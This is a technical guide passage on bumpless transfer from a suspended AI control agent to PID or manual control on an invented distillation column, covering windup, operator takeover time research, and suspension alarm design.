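Let u be the distillate setpoint that the level controller sends and e the level minus its setpoint. The sign of e is the reverse of the one in the general PID formula, because the outflow has to rise when the level is too high. K is the gain, Ti the integral time and I₀ the integral term at the moment of transfer. Then

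u(t) = K × e(t) + I₀ + (K/Ti) × ∫ e dt

The integral runs from the moment of transfer, so it is zero at first and the first output is K × e(0) + I₀. For this to equal the agent's last command,

I₀ = last command − K × e(0)

In the earlier surge example, the column's level controller had a gain of 40 m³/h per metre. Suppose engineers have since lowered it to 30. The level rises by 2 m an hour in the surge, so a gain of 40 would require the flow to rise by 1.3 m³/h each minute, more than the permitted 1 m³/h. A gain of 30 would require it to rise at exactly the permitted rate.

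When the agent stops, the level is 1.6 m, the setpoint is 1.5 m and the last command is 20 m³/h. The proportional part is 30 × 0.1 = 3 m³/h, so the integral has to start at 17 m³/h for the first output to match the last command. Because the level is still too high, the output then starts to rise. With an integral time of one hour, it initially rises at 3 m³/h per hour, which is slow enough for the equipment downstream.

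Now suppose the controller has kept an integral of 12 from its last use, when the column was making less product. Its first output is 3 + 12 = 15 m³/h, which cuts the flow by a quarter even though the level is already too high.

The damage is greater if the surge to 60 m³/h of condensate begins at the same moment. The distillate flow then has to reach 32 m³/h to balance the drum. On proportional action alone, the level settles at

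level at transfer + (required flow − first output) / K

After the clean transfer, this is 1.6 + 12/30 = 2.0 m. After the transfer with the stale integral, it is 1.6 + 17/30 = 2.17 m, above the 2.1 m alarm.

Integral action lowers both peaks. With an integral time of one hour, the level peaks at about 1.9 m after the clean transfer and 2.0 m after the stale one, so neither sets off the alarm. But engineers often give level controllers slow integral action so that the vessel can absorb surges, and the slower the action, the closer the peaks come to 2.0 and 2.17 m.

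Other terms in the controller also affect the starting value. Rosemount's PID block can add a feedforward term, which responds to a measured disturbance before it affects the level. If that term is F, the integral has to start at

I₀ = last command − K × e(0) − F

Suppose the column's feedforward term, F, is the condensate flow minus the reflux flow, normally 20 m³/h. The integral then has to start at −3. If engineers add F but leave the integral at 17, the first output is 40 m³/h, twice what it should be.

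A controller without an integral term can't be adjusted in this way, and PLCnext warns that its PID block switches from manual to automatic without shocks only if it has an integral part. One remedy is a temporary offset, or bias, that makes the controller's first output match the previous one and then fades. NI lists a parameter that sets how many seconds such a bias takes to move from its working value to the operator's value.

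### How the waiting controller gets its starting value

The simplest mistake is to leave the fallback controller calculating while its output is disconnected from the process. Suppose the agent deliberately holds the level at 1.6 m overnight. The level controller, with its setpoint at 1.5 m, has a constant 0.1 m error and adds 3 m³/h to its integral every hour. After eight hours its output would reach 44 m³/h. If it then took over, the level would fall towards 0.8 m before the integral recovered, even with the flow capped at 36 m³/h.

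This is integral windup, the growth of the integral term while the controller's output can't correct the error. It can also happen in a connected controller. Schneider Electric's *FB_PID Function Block* describes the usual case, in which a valve reaches its limit and the error keeps accumulating.

In Foundation Fieldbus, a waiting controller avoids windup by not running its normal calculation. While the agent sets the flow, the level controller stays in initialization manual mode and copies the flow controller's setpoint to its own output. It receives that setpoint through a return signal called back-calculation. If the agent stops at 20 m³/h, the level controller's output is already 20, and the controller calculates the integral of 17 itself.

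The flow controller then requests initialisation and sends the level controller its current setpoint. The level controller matches that value and acknowledges, and the flow controller enters cascade. Until then, the flow controller stays in automatic and holds its setpoint.

Engineers can send back the measured flow instead of the setpoint. The two are close when the flow controller is keeping up, but can differ substantially when the valve has reached its limit. If the agent's last command was 36 m³/h and the fully open valve passes only 28, a level controller that starts from 36 has to reduce its output by 8 m³/h before the valve begins to close. Starting from 28 avoids that delay. But measured flow is noisy and lags behind a setpoint the agent has just changed, so the setpoint is probably better when the valve has capacity to spare.

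### Setpoint tracking and rate limits

Setpoint tracking makes the transfer smooth by removing the error. While the level controller is on standby, its setpoint follows the measured level. At the transfer, the setpoint is 1.6 m, the error is zero and the integral starts at 20 m³/h.

The controller then regulates the level at 1.6 m. That does little harm, but if the agent had failed with the level at 2.0 m, the controller would hold it there, 10 cm below the alarm, until someone lowered the setpoint. A controller with a fixed setpoint of 1.5 m would start from the same flow and immediately begin to bring the level down. A fixed setpoint is therefore better for a drum with a known safe level, while tracking suits variables whose present value is as good a target as any, such as a temperature the agent has been adjusting to save energy.

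A rate limit can make an unavoidable change more gradual. In Endress+Hauser's system, however, a PID block's setpoint rate limits work only in automatic mode, so they wouldn't restrict the flow setpoints that the level controller sends in cascade. The column's limit of 1 m³/h per minute therefore has to be in a separate limiter between the two controllers, and the limiter has to send its actual output back to the level controller. Otherwise the level controller winds up whenever the flow lags behind the setpoint it sends.

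Rate limits can also hide a bad starting value. If a limiter spread the drop from 20 to 15 m³/h over five minutes, the operator would see a smooth line on the trend display. But the integral would still be 5 m³/h too low, and on proportional action the surge would still take the level to 2.17 m.

### The order for connected loops

In a cascade, the plant should put the lower controller in service first, because the flow controller has to be holding a steady flow before the level controller can match it. Fieldbus blocks enforce this order by keeping the upper block in initialization manual until the lower block is ready for cascade. Without that protection, an operator who switches the level controller to automatic too early causes the windup described above.

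Loops can also affect each other without being in the same cascade. Suppose a server failure removes both the agent that controls the drum level and the agent that sets the steam flow. Level control should be transferred first, because the level could reach the trip within 27 minutes during the surge and any change in steam flow soon affects the drum. The DCS can hold the steam setpoint in the meantime, if the column tolerates that. If too much steam is causing the surge, the steam flow has to be reduced immediately.

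How long to wait before transferring the steam controller depends on how fast the level settles. With proportional action, the time constant is the drum's cross-section divided by the gain, 6/30 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. About 95% of the change happens within three time constants, so an operator might wait 36 minutes. If both controllers started together and the level began to swing, it would be hard to tell which one was causing it.

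### When the last command was wrong

Bumpless transfer relies on the last command being a good starting point, which can be true even of a command the agent meant to change soon. For example, if the PID controller takes over from the agent's temporary command of 23 m³/h when the level is 20 cm too high, the proportional part is 6 m³/h and the integral part starts at 17 m³/h. The controller then reduces the flow as the level falls.

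Matching the agent's last command is riskier if that command was corrupted. Suppose an intruder's false readings have led the agent to command 17 m³/h, and the level is 1.6 m when the security team cuts the agent off. Matching that command starts the integral term at 14. With the normal 48 m³/h of condensate, the level rises to about 1.7 m on proportional action and then recovers. In the surge, it reaches the alarm at 2.1 m. If the last command was 10 m³/h, the level settles at 2.33 m in the surge, only 7 cm below the trip.

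Matching a low command also makes the column harder to recover. During the surge, a controller that starts from 10 m³/h needs 22 minutes to reach 32 m³/h at the permitted rate. The level rises by 0.67 m in that time, so the controller has to take over before the level reaches 1.73 m, compared with 2.2 m when it starts from 20 m³/h.

The plant should therefore accept a visible change in flow when the last command is suspect. The DCS can put the flow controller in automatic, enter 20 m³/h as its setpoint, and let the level controller match that value before the cascade starts. The setpoint rate limit does apply in automatic, so going from 17 to 20 m³/h takes three minutes.

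If the flow meters are trustworthy, the condensate flow minus the reflux flow may be a better starting value. In the surge, the DCS would then raise the distillate flow towards 32 m³/h at the permitted rate without waiting for the level to rise.

SHED_OPT doesn't allow for this distinction, because it is a fixed setting and the block can't detect why the setpoints stopped. Engineers can leave the normal shed in place for network failures and write a separate sequence for the security team's cut-off and for bad commands detected by monitors. The sequence should run in the DCS and use the 20 m³/h value stored there.

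### Signs of a poor transfer

The easiest way to detect a faulty transfer is to look for a step in the output when control changes over. For every transfer, the DCS can subtract the agent's last command from the new controller's first output and record the difference. On the column, a difference of −5 m³/h would point to the stale integral. The check should use the output before any rate limiter, because the limiter would hide the step.

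Oscillation takes longer to appear. For a PI controller on a drum like this one, the level returns without oscillating only if

Ti ≥ 4 × cross-section / K

The shortest integral time that meets this condition is 36 minutes with a gain of 40 and 48 minutes with a gain of 30. Engineers who lower the gain to make the controller gentler can therefore make the level oscillate if they don't lengthen the integral time too. At an integral time of 10 minutes, the level would swing with a period of about 77 minutes, and an operator might not recognise the pattern until the second swing. Two loops that respond to each other can also cause oscillation, which engineers can check for by holding one loop steady for a while.

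Repeated switching usually comes from an unreliable connection combined with a "normal return" setting. Suppose the link drops for four minutes in every ten. The flow controller sheds three minutes into each outage and returns a minute later, so control switches 12 times an hour. Too short a timer can have the same effect. With SHED_RCAS set to 30 seconds, the block would shed between the agent's one-minute writes even when everything is working. Counting mode changes per hour reveals either fault, and a "no return" setting limits the block to a single shed.

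Loops left in manual are the hardest to notice because nothing moves. Rosemount's PID block reverts to manual when its input has a bad status, and the "Target to Manual if Bad IN" option also changes the target mode. With that option, a level signal that fails for a few seconds could leave the column without level control until someone intervenes. "Shed to Manual, no return" likewise leaves the flow controller in manual until someone intervenes.

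To find these loops, the DCS has to compare each loop's actual mode with the mode it is supposed to run in. Comparing the actual mode with the target mode won't find them, because both are now manual. Fieldbus blocks have a "normal mode" field that can store the mode the loop is supposed to run in, but Endress+Hauser warns that not all devices support it, so these modes may have to be stored in the DCS.

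When the target and actual modes differ, the block can't reach its target mode. For example, the flow controller might have cascade as its target but remain in automatic because the back-calculation link is broken. NI's *Foundation Fieldbus Operational Modes* recommends checking the block's error parameter, which often identifies the cause. Someone should make this check on the column within a few minutes of every suspension.

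## How much time operators need to take over

If the invented column's PID level controller is out of service when the agent stops, an operator has to control the drum level. The operator must notice the suspension, work out what the column is doing, choose a distillate flow, enter it and wait for the level to respond. Takeover time runs from the first signal until the operator has the process under effective control. It is usually much longer than the time needed to change a setpoint, mainly because someone who has been supervising an agent starts with a poor understanding of what the process is doing.

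### Why supervising an agent is poor preparation

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate partly because they regard operators as unreliable, yet leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. These tasks often include taking over when the automation fails.

An operator who controls a process by hand keeps a constantly updated mental picture of it, based more on predictions and earlier decisions than on raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who replaces an agent without warning doesn't get this time, and if they have to act quickly, they must do so with very little information.

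Telling operators to watch more closely doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source for more than about half an hour when little happened there. Making operators log readings is not much better, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. Suppose the steam flow on the column has risen slowly overnight, and the agent has kept the level trend flat by raising the distillate flow from 20 to 26 m³/h. An operator who takes over and enters the usual 20 m³/h would make the level rise by a metre an hour.

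Manual control is also a skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new value with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. An operator who is out of practice may do the same, and then can't easily tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. The skill fades over months of disuse, which slows the operator in the first few minutes of a takeover.

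Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies, and the automation of 1983 was much simpler than a learning agent. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which critically revisits her paper, stresses that human variability is indispensable and that few of the common human-factors solutions would work without it. The operator is therefore more than a slow controller. The ability to improvise is a good reason to have a person in the control room, but it doesn't make the takeover any faster.

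### Experiments on failed automation

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested how people perform when automation fails after they have been "out of the loop", meaning that they only supervised while the automation made the decisions. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, until the system failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The amount of control people had kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the low awareness was a shift from active to passive processing, since people who only watch decisions seem to absorb less than people who make them.

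In 2014, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pooled results of this kind from 18 studies in a meta-analysis, which they summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A higher degree of automation (DOA) went with better performance and less workload while the automation worked, but with worse performance and lower situation awareness when it failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

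Few of the 18 studies reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each study by how much was automated and by how well people performed, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The correlation averaged +0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 when people had to do the task by hand after a breakdown.

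The second figure fell to −0.90 in studies comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose actions. That fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, and it is discouraging for process agents, most of which choose actions. But judging from the published correlations, the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, so it is weak evidence.

One possible remedy is to leave part of the task with the person. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) studied intermediate levels of automation in a dynamic control task. The meta-analysis found almost no relation in that experiment between the amount of automation and manual performance after a failure. The column's operator could stay involved by, for example, approving the agent's larger setpoint changes, but nobody seems to have shown that this shortens a takeover in a plant.

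### Do the results apply to trained operators?

Most participants in these studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four offer little support for the effect. One of the four, with air traffic controllers, found no effect. A panel operator with 20 years on the unit can fall back on deep knowledge that a student who learned the task that morning doesn't have.

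Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also presented their own evidence from nuclear control-room simulators in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. They reanalysed four studies, three from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. In one of these, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for periods when a crew had lost touch with the plant. They found 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that performance had not dropped as expected.

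Two of the other studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written procedure the computer carried out. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but did not affect workload, situation awareness or performance during a failure. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and could ignore the automated procedures. In the second, situation awareness rose with automation, but operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty.

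*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect against a full-scope simulator study with expert operators and reported no support for it. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment could not settle the matter. A valve in the plant failed, but the computerised procedures kept working. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The situation awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values.

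The objection about the valve is decisive for planning a suspension because the experiment left out the event the plant has to prepare for. It doesn't follow that the lumberjack effect holds for professionals, which Wickens and colleagues themselves call an open issue. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe confirmed some of the laboratory results with experts, using a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation. Johnson (2025) still describes the trade-off as clear, which seems too confident given the dispute. A plant should probably expect some loss in operator performance and measure it, since none of these studies gives a takeover time in minutes that the plant could use.

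### A chemical control room with AI advice

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment to a process plant. It simulated a formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them taking a master's degree in chemical engineering. A group of 23 used on-screen procedures, and the other 25 also had an AI system that detected faults and recommended specific actions. The AI system combined a probabilistic model of the process with reinforcement learning.

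Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, a tank's automatic pressure control failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a field operator had to make a repair while the participant kept the reactor from overheating.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues timed how long participants took to switch from automatic to manual control, and how long they took to act, for instance by setting the nitrogen valve correctly. Their table gives no unit, but only seconds make sense, so the averages below are converted from seconds to minutes.

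| Fault | Switch to manual, no AI | Switch to manual, with AI | Act, no AI | Act, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 4.6 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Nitrogen supply | 4.4 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Reactor temperature | 3.2 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 11.3 |

The AI group was faster throughout, but the difference in time to act was statistically significant only for the second fault. The times also varied widely between people. In the group without AI, the standard deviation for the third fault was about 3.5 minutes.

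The AI group scored significantly lower on situation awareness when researchers asked questions during the task, but the two groups did not differ when participants rated their own awareness afterwards. People who follow good advice may not notice how little they have taken in, so a plant shouldn't rely on asking operators whether they feel ready to take over.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues' data only partly support their claim that the AI reduced workload. The overall workload score and five of its six components were about the same in both groups, and only frustration was lower in the AI group. That group's heart rate was also lower, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

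Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed data from 47 participants in what appears to be the same experiment, so their results are not a replication. They report increased situation awareness in the abstract but warn in the introduction that it may fall. Both papers state that people can become too reliant on the advice.

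The participants without the AI had worked unaided from the start and expected a fault, so the study did not test losing the AI during one. An operator whose agent disappears during a disturbance may well understand the situation less than they did, so their times are perhaps optimistic. However, the participants were mostly students, and more experience would tend to make operators faster.

### Why figures from driving don't transfer

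Studies of partly automated cars usually measure takeover times in seconds. They tend to count the time until the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or starts to steer or brake. The driver can see the road at a glance, has probably steered and braked thousands of times, and feels the car respond almost immediately.

An operator can't see into a reflux drum and has to work out the state of the column from several readings, some of which may be wrong. A correction may take minutes to show its effect, and the operator may also be looking after several other units. The operator could change the distillate setpoint within ten seconds of a signal, but the new value might still be wrong.

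The crash of Air France flight 447 shows that a crew can react quickly and still fail to take over effectively. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 fell into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. France's air-accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its final report of July 2012 that the airspeed readings had become inconsistent, probably because ice crystals blocked the probes that supply them. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections.

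One of the two co-pilots in the cockpit took the controls within seconds and made nose-up inputs, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. According to the BEA, the crew never identified the stall and probably never understood that the original problem was only a loss of airspeed information. The co-pilots had never been trained in flight to fly manually at high altitude. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although the airspeed readings had been wrong for only about a minute.

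The same kind of fault can occur in a plant, where a bad reading may suspend the agent and also mislead the operator who takes over. If the column's level signal fails, the operator loses the agent and the most useful measurement at once. This is another reason to start with the preset distillate flow, which doesn't depend on the level signal, if the other flows are normal.

### A takeover budget for the column

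A takeover budget divides the takeover into steps and compares their total duration with the time to limit. The times below are assumptions for the invented column.

| Step | Assumed minutes | The step ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | The operator has opened the column's display |
| Understand | 5 | The operator knows the level, how fast it is rising and what now sets the distillate flow |
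| Decide | 3 | The operator has chosen a new distillate setpoint |
| Act | 2 | The operator has entered it and confirmed that the flow is changing |
| Process response | 5 | The level has stopped rising |
| Total | 16 | |

The budget allows 5 minutes for the process response. This assumes that during the surge the operator can raise the distillate flow from 20 to 32 m³/h at 1.2 m³/h per minute, slightly faster than the PID controller's limit. The increase takes 10 minutes, during which the level rises by about 17 cm, as much as it would in 5 minutes at the full rate of 2 m an hour. At the PID controller's limit of 1 m³/h per minute, the budget would have to allow 6 minutes.

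If the surge begins just after the agent's last write, the DCS detects the loss 3 minutes later and can signal it 24 minutes before the trip.

margin = time to limit at the signal − takeover time = 24 − 16 = 8 minutes

The level then peaks at about 2.13 m, just above the high-level alarm and well short of the trip at 2.4 m.

An operator who learns of the suspension only from the level alarm has 9 minutes until the trip, which is 7 minutes too few. The column trips 2 minutes before the operator has finished entering the new setpoint. The operator works as fast as before but starts 15 minutes later because of the wait for the alarm. The DCS therefore has to notify the operator when the agent is suspended, even if the level looks stable.

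The 8-minute margin is easily used up. If understanding the column took 15 minutes, the lower of Bainbridge's figures for getting a feel for a process, the total would be 26 minutes, 2 more than the operator has. In the formaldehyde experiment, unaided participants took an average of 13.1 minutes to act on the third fault, while this budget allows 11 minutes from notice to action. Using their average would cut the margin to about 6 minutes. An operator who is busy with another unit for 10 minutes would miss the limit. Such a delay is a real danger if the same server failure has also suspended the agent that filters alarms.

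The prepared instruction to set the distillate flow to the condensate flow minus the reflux flow can shorten the time the operator needs to understand the situation and decide what to do, because it requires only two trustworthy flow readings and a subtraction. The operator can work out the rest of the situation while the level settles.

### Measuring the times at a real site

A site should replace the assumed takeover times with times measured from its own operators. The best place to start is a plant simulator, where trainers can suspend the agent in the middle of a disturbance without risking the equipment. The exercises should come without warning during ordinary shifts, including nights, after the agent has been running normally for a while. Operators who expect a suspension will probably prepare for it, which would make their times too short.

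The DCS log can supply most of the timings:

- when the suspension signal appeared
- when the operator first opened the right display
- when the operator made the first correct change
- when the level stopped rising

Trainers can't tell from the log when the operator understood the situation, but they can pause some exercises and ask what the level is, which way it is moving and what is now controlling the distillate flow. Mietkiewicz and colleagues asked their questions while the task was running, which keeps the exercise realistic. Questions can take up time or give hints, though, so it is better to measure total takeover time in exercises without them.

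Average times are the wrong basis for the budget, since about half of all takeovers would be slower. A site might aim for a time that 95% of takeovers would meet. If it runs n comparable exercises and uses the slowest, the chance that this time is long enough is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

That gives 64% for 20 exercises and 95% for 59. Most sites will run fewer than 59 exercises for one fallback, so they should add a margin to the slowest time they observe. They should also count a wrong action as a failed takeover, even if it was quick, because leaving those exercises out would make the time budget look most adequate for the situations operators understood least.

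### When manual control is an acceptable fallback

Bainbridge considered a manual response usable if the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. She wrote that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the consequences are unacceptable, the process should not be built. When a failure is slower than that but doesn't allow several minutes, operators can gain time with heavily practised actions. If the response needs more actions than an operator can complete in time, the control system has to carry out some of them.

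When an agent is suspended, manual control is acceptable if even a slow takeover would finish before the largest credible disturbance pushed the process to a limit. The signal to take over has to come from the DCS, and the operator has to know the task, have practised it and be free to do it. The readings and controls the task requires must also keep working without the agent.

On the column, manual control is a good fallback when the excess flow into the drum is small. At an excess of 1 m³/h, an operator who waits for the level alarm still has 1.8 hours before the trip. If taking over requires 16 minutes, an operator who relies on that alarm can handle an excess of just under 7 m³/h. In the full surge, the operator can take over in time only by responding to the earlier signal, and even then one telephone call could use up the spare time.

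An automatic shutdown deadline in the DCS would make manual control during the surge easier to justify. An orderly shutdown must begin within 17 minutes of the start of the surge, and an operator who keeps to the time budget will have changed the flow by minute 14. The DCS could start the shutdown at minute 17 unless the distillate flow is rising fast enough by then. Abbas and colleagues suggest a more ambitious version, in which software predicts from the process data and the operator's actions whether the operator will cope, and they report 95.8% accuracy in their own experiment. A fixed deadline is much easier to test and doesn't make the fallback depend on another AI model.

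Automatic parking, the decision table's choice for this case, is still the better first fallback even with the deadline. It doesn't depend on the operator making a correct diagnosis in five minutes, and the operator can use that time to check that the column is moving to half load.

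## Designing the suspension alarm, messages and displays

During the surge on the invented column, the DCS can signal the loss of the agent 15 minutes before the level alarm would sound, and an operator needs those minutes. But not every suspension should set off an alarm. If the fallback works, most suspensions require nothing from the operator, and needless alarms do harm. The Institution of Chemical Engineers Safety Centre's guidance *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) warns that operators stop believing a poorly performing alarm system and develop habits of ignoring it.

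### Alarm, alert or status change

Two standards cover alarms in process plants, the American ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Under the ISA-18.2 definition, reproduced in ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), an alarm indicates an equipment malfunction, process deviation or other abnormal condition, but only one "requiring a timely response".

exida's *Alarm Management Services, Alarm Rationalization, ANSI/ISA-18.2-2009, EEMUA 191* turns this definition into tests. The signal must be for the operator, not for an engineer or a manager. It must indicate a problem, and there must be a defined response that corrects it. If the column's PID level controller has taken over, the loss of the agent is still a malfunction, but the operator has nothing to correct, so the suspension fails the last test. If the PID controller is out of service and the operator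 has 24 minutes to stop the drum from filling, the same suspension passes all of them.

A suspension that isn't an alarm still needs to appear on the screen or in the log. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of the widely used guide EEMUA 191, has separate sections for alerts, events and prompts. Sites define these terms differently. On the column, an alert is a notice the operator can read when there is time, an event is a status change logged silently, and a prompt asks the operator to confirm a planned step.

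| Situation on the column | What the operator must do | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Planned suspension, PID level controller confirmed | Confirm the handover beforehand | Prompt, then event |
| Unplanned suspension, PID level controller confirmed | Nothing urgent | Alert |
| Level reading suspect, preset distillate flow in force | Send someone to check the level at the drum | Alarm |
| PID controller unavailable, automatic parking under way | Prepare the neighbouring units for half load | Alarm |
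| PID controller and parking both unavailable | Set the distillate flow | Alarm |
| DCS can't confirm any fallback | Find out what controls the flow, and take over | Alarm |

After every suspension, the DCS can compare the modes and raise an alarm if they don't match, so the need for this check doesn't make the suspension alert itself an alarm.

The right signal depends on whether the fallback has engaged, so the DCS should wait for the result, for up to perhaps ten seconds, and then send one message that covers both the suspension and the fallback. The level rises by about half a centimetre in that time, even in the surge. If the DCS signalled the suspension immediately, it would have to sound an alarm and then withdraw it whenever the PID controller took over normally.

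### Working out the priority

Operators use an alarm's priority to decide which of several alarms to deal with first. Engineers set the priority during rationalisation, a review in which a team checks whether each alarm is justified. According to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, the team records the basis for the alarm, the consequence of the deviation, the expected operator action, the time available for it, and the alarm's class and priority.

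For the column without a PID controller or parking, the consequence is a trip, and the action is to raise the distillate flow. The time available is shorter than the 24 minutes to the trip, because the level keeps rising for a while after the operator acts:

time for the operator = time to trip at the signal − process response = 24 − 5 = 19 minutes

The operator's steps in the takeover budget take 11 of those minutes. If less time had been available to the operator, even the highest alarm priority would not have helped, and the plant would have needed an automatic response instead.

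EEMUA's appendix on prioritisation covers severity and time to consequence, and one of its example methods combines factors in a matrix. An invented matrix for the column might look like this:

| Time for the operator | Wasted energy or off-specification product | Trip of the column |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | Medium | High |
| 10 to 30 minutes | Low | High |
| 30 minutes to 3 hours | Low | Medium |
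| Over 3 hours | Alert only | Low |

The loss of all level control is therefore a high-priority alarm. The parking alarm has low priority because a late response mainly reduces product quality in the neighbouring units. Its priority should change to high if the load stops falling before the column reaches its parking point.

The matrix gives a misleading priority if the drum is nearly in balance when the agent stops. At an excess of 1 m³/h, the trip is 5.4 hours away, which would make the alarm low priority. But the surge could begin a minute later, after the operator has put the message aside. Engineers should therefore base the priority on the largest credible surge and have the message show the current time to trip.

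High-priority alarms should be rare. The IChemE Safety Centre's benchmark is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. A console that receives one alarm every ten minutes gets 144 a day, of which about 7 should be high priority. Alarms for the column agent's 12 suspensions a year, most of them covered by the PID controller, would barely change that share.

### What the message must contain

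IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the current edition of IEC 62682, describes the main function of an alarm system as notifying operators and supporting their response. It divides the operator's work into the stages of detection, diagnosis and response. Most of the takeover time goes to diagnosis and response, which a message that helps only with detection does not shorten.

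Suppose the surge begins at 03:10, just after the agent's last setpoint. The DCS declares the agent lost at 03:13, with the PID controller out for repair and automatic parking disabled. A poor message would read:

*03:13 AI-LIC-204 REMOTE SP COMMS FAIL*

An operator could reasonably take this for a network fault and call the IT department. Neither the message nor the flow controller's display shows that the drum has lost its level control.

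A better design puts one short line in the alarm list:

*03:13 HIGH. Reflux drum: no level control. Raise distillate flow before 03:27.*

Selecting the line opens a panel with the rest:

| Question | Text on the panel |
|---|---|
| What stopped? | Drum level agent, at 03:13 |
| Who or what stopped it? | DCS watchdog: no setpoint for 3 minutes, cause unknown |
| What controls each loop now? | Distillate flow: flow controller, holding 20 m³/h. Reflux flow: flow controller, normal. Drum level: nothing |
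| What is the process doing? | Level 1.6 m, rising 2 m an hour. Trip expected at 03:37 |
| What must the operator do? | Raise distillate flow to condensate minus reflux, now 60 − 28 = 32 m³/h, over 10 minutes. Then watch the level |
| By when? | Flow must be rising by 03:27, or the DCS starts an orderly shutdown |
| Which agent actions are in doubt? | The 20 m³/h setpoint predates the surge. No sign of false data |

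The expected trip time is better given as a clock time than as a duration, because an operator who reads "within 14 minutes" 3 minutes late has only 11 minutes left. The DCS should calculate this time from the flow balance and update it as the flows change.

The last line of the panel matters most after a security suspension, because without it a conscientious operator might look up the agent's last setpoint and restore it. In the earlier example, where an intruder fed the agent false level readings, the line might read, "All setpoints since 01:40 suspect. Do not restore 17 m³/h."

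If the PID controller has taken over, the alert can be much shorter: "03:13 Drum level agent lost. PID level controller in control. No action needed." It should still open the same panel, because the operator may want to know why the agent stopped.

### Why the agent can't announce its own suspension

The DCS has to supply all of this text. *Degradation and Recovery*, the wiki page on advisory agents in nuclear plants, distinguishes three kinds of agent failure. In an explicit failure, the agent reports an error or its program ends with a detectable signal. In a silent failure, the output stops, and nobody can tell at first whether the agent has crashed or has nothing to report. In a degraded failure, the output continues but gets worse. An agent could announce only some of the explicit failures, and explicit failures are already the easiest to detect.

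A working agent is also a poor source for the suspension notice. An intruder who controls the agent can send a reassuring or false notice. A language model might also describe the same suspension differently each time, or name a fallback that isn't running. Engineers should write the text in advance, store it in the DCS, and have the DCS fill in the levels, flows and times from its own readings.

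The agent may have useful information about why it stopped, such as a constraint that left it no permitted action. The panel can include that explanation, labelled as the agent's own account. The explanation shouldn't affect the alarm's priority or instruction, or delay the rest of the message.

The route to the screen needs the same separation. A notice that passes through the agent's server or gateway will fail together with them.

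### From advance notice to the return

Some suspensions allow advance notice. Half an hour before planned maintenance, the DCS can show the operator what will take over and ask for confirmation that the column is steady. If the condensate flow is surging, the operator can postpone the work. If a model withdrawal is announced weeks ahead, the warning belongs in the shift instructions, not on the alarm screen.

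An unplanned suspension starts with the single signal at 03:13. If nobody responds, the signal has to reach more people while there is still time:

| Time | Condition | What the DCS does |
|---|---|---|
| 03:13 | Agent lost, no fallback available | Sounds the alarm at the column's console |
| 03:15 | Nobody has acknowledged the alarm | Sounds it at the next console and calls the shift supervisor |
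| 03:22 | Distillate setpoint unchanged | Calls the supervisor again, even if someone has acknowledged the alarm |
| 03:27 | Distillate flow not rising fast enough | Starts the orderly shutdown |

The 03:22 step is necessary because an operator can acknowledge an alarm just to silence it. By then, the 9 minutes that the takeover budget allows for noticing, understanding and deciding have passed, so an unchanged setpoint suggests that the operator is confused or busy elsewhere. The supervisor could help with the column or take over the operator's other units.

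Once an operator or a controller has the column under control, the alarm should clear and a permanent mode display should replace it. This display, next to the drum level, can show one of five labels: "agent", "PID", "operator", "parked" or "no control". The label should come from the controllers' actual modes, and the labels should differ in wording or shape as well as colour so that colour-blind operators can tell them apart. *Degradation and Recovery* similarly recommends a separate display mode for each of its four degraded states.

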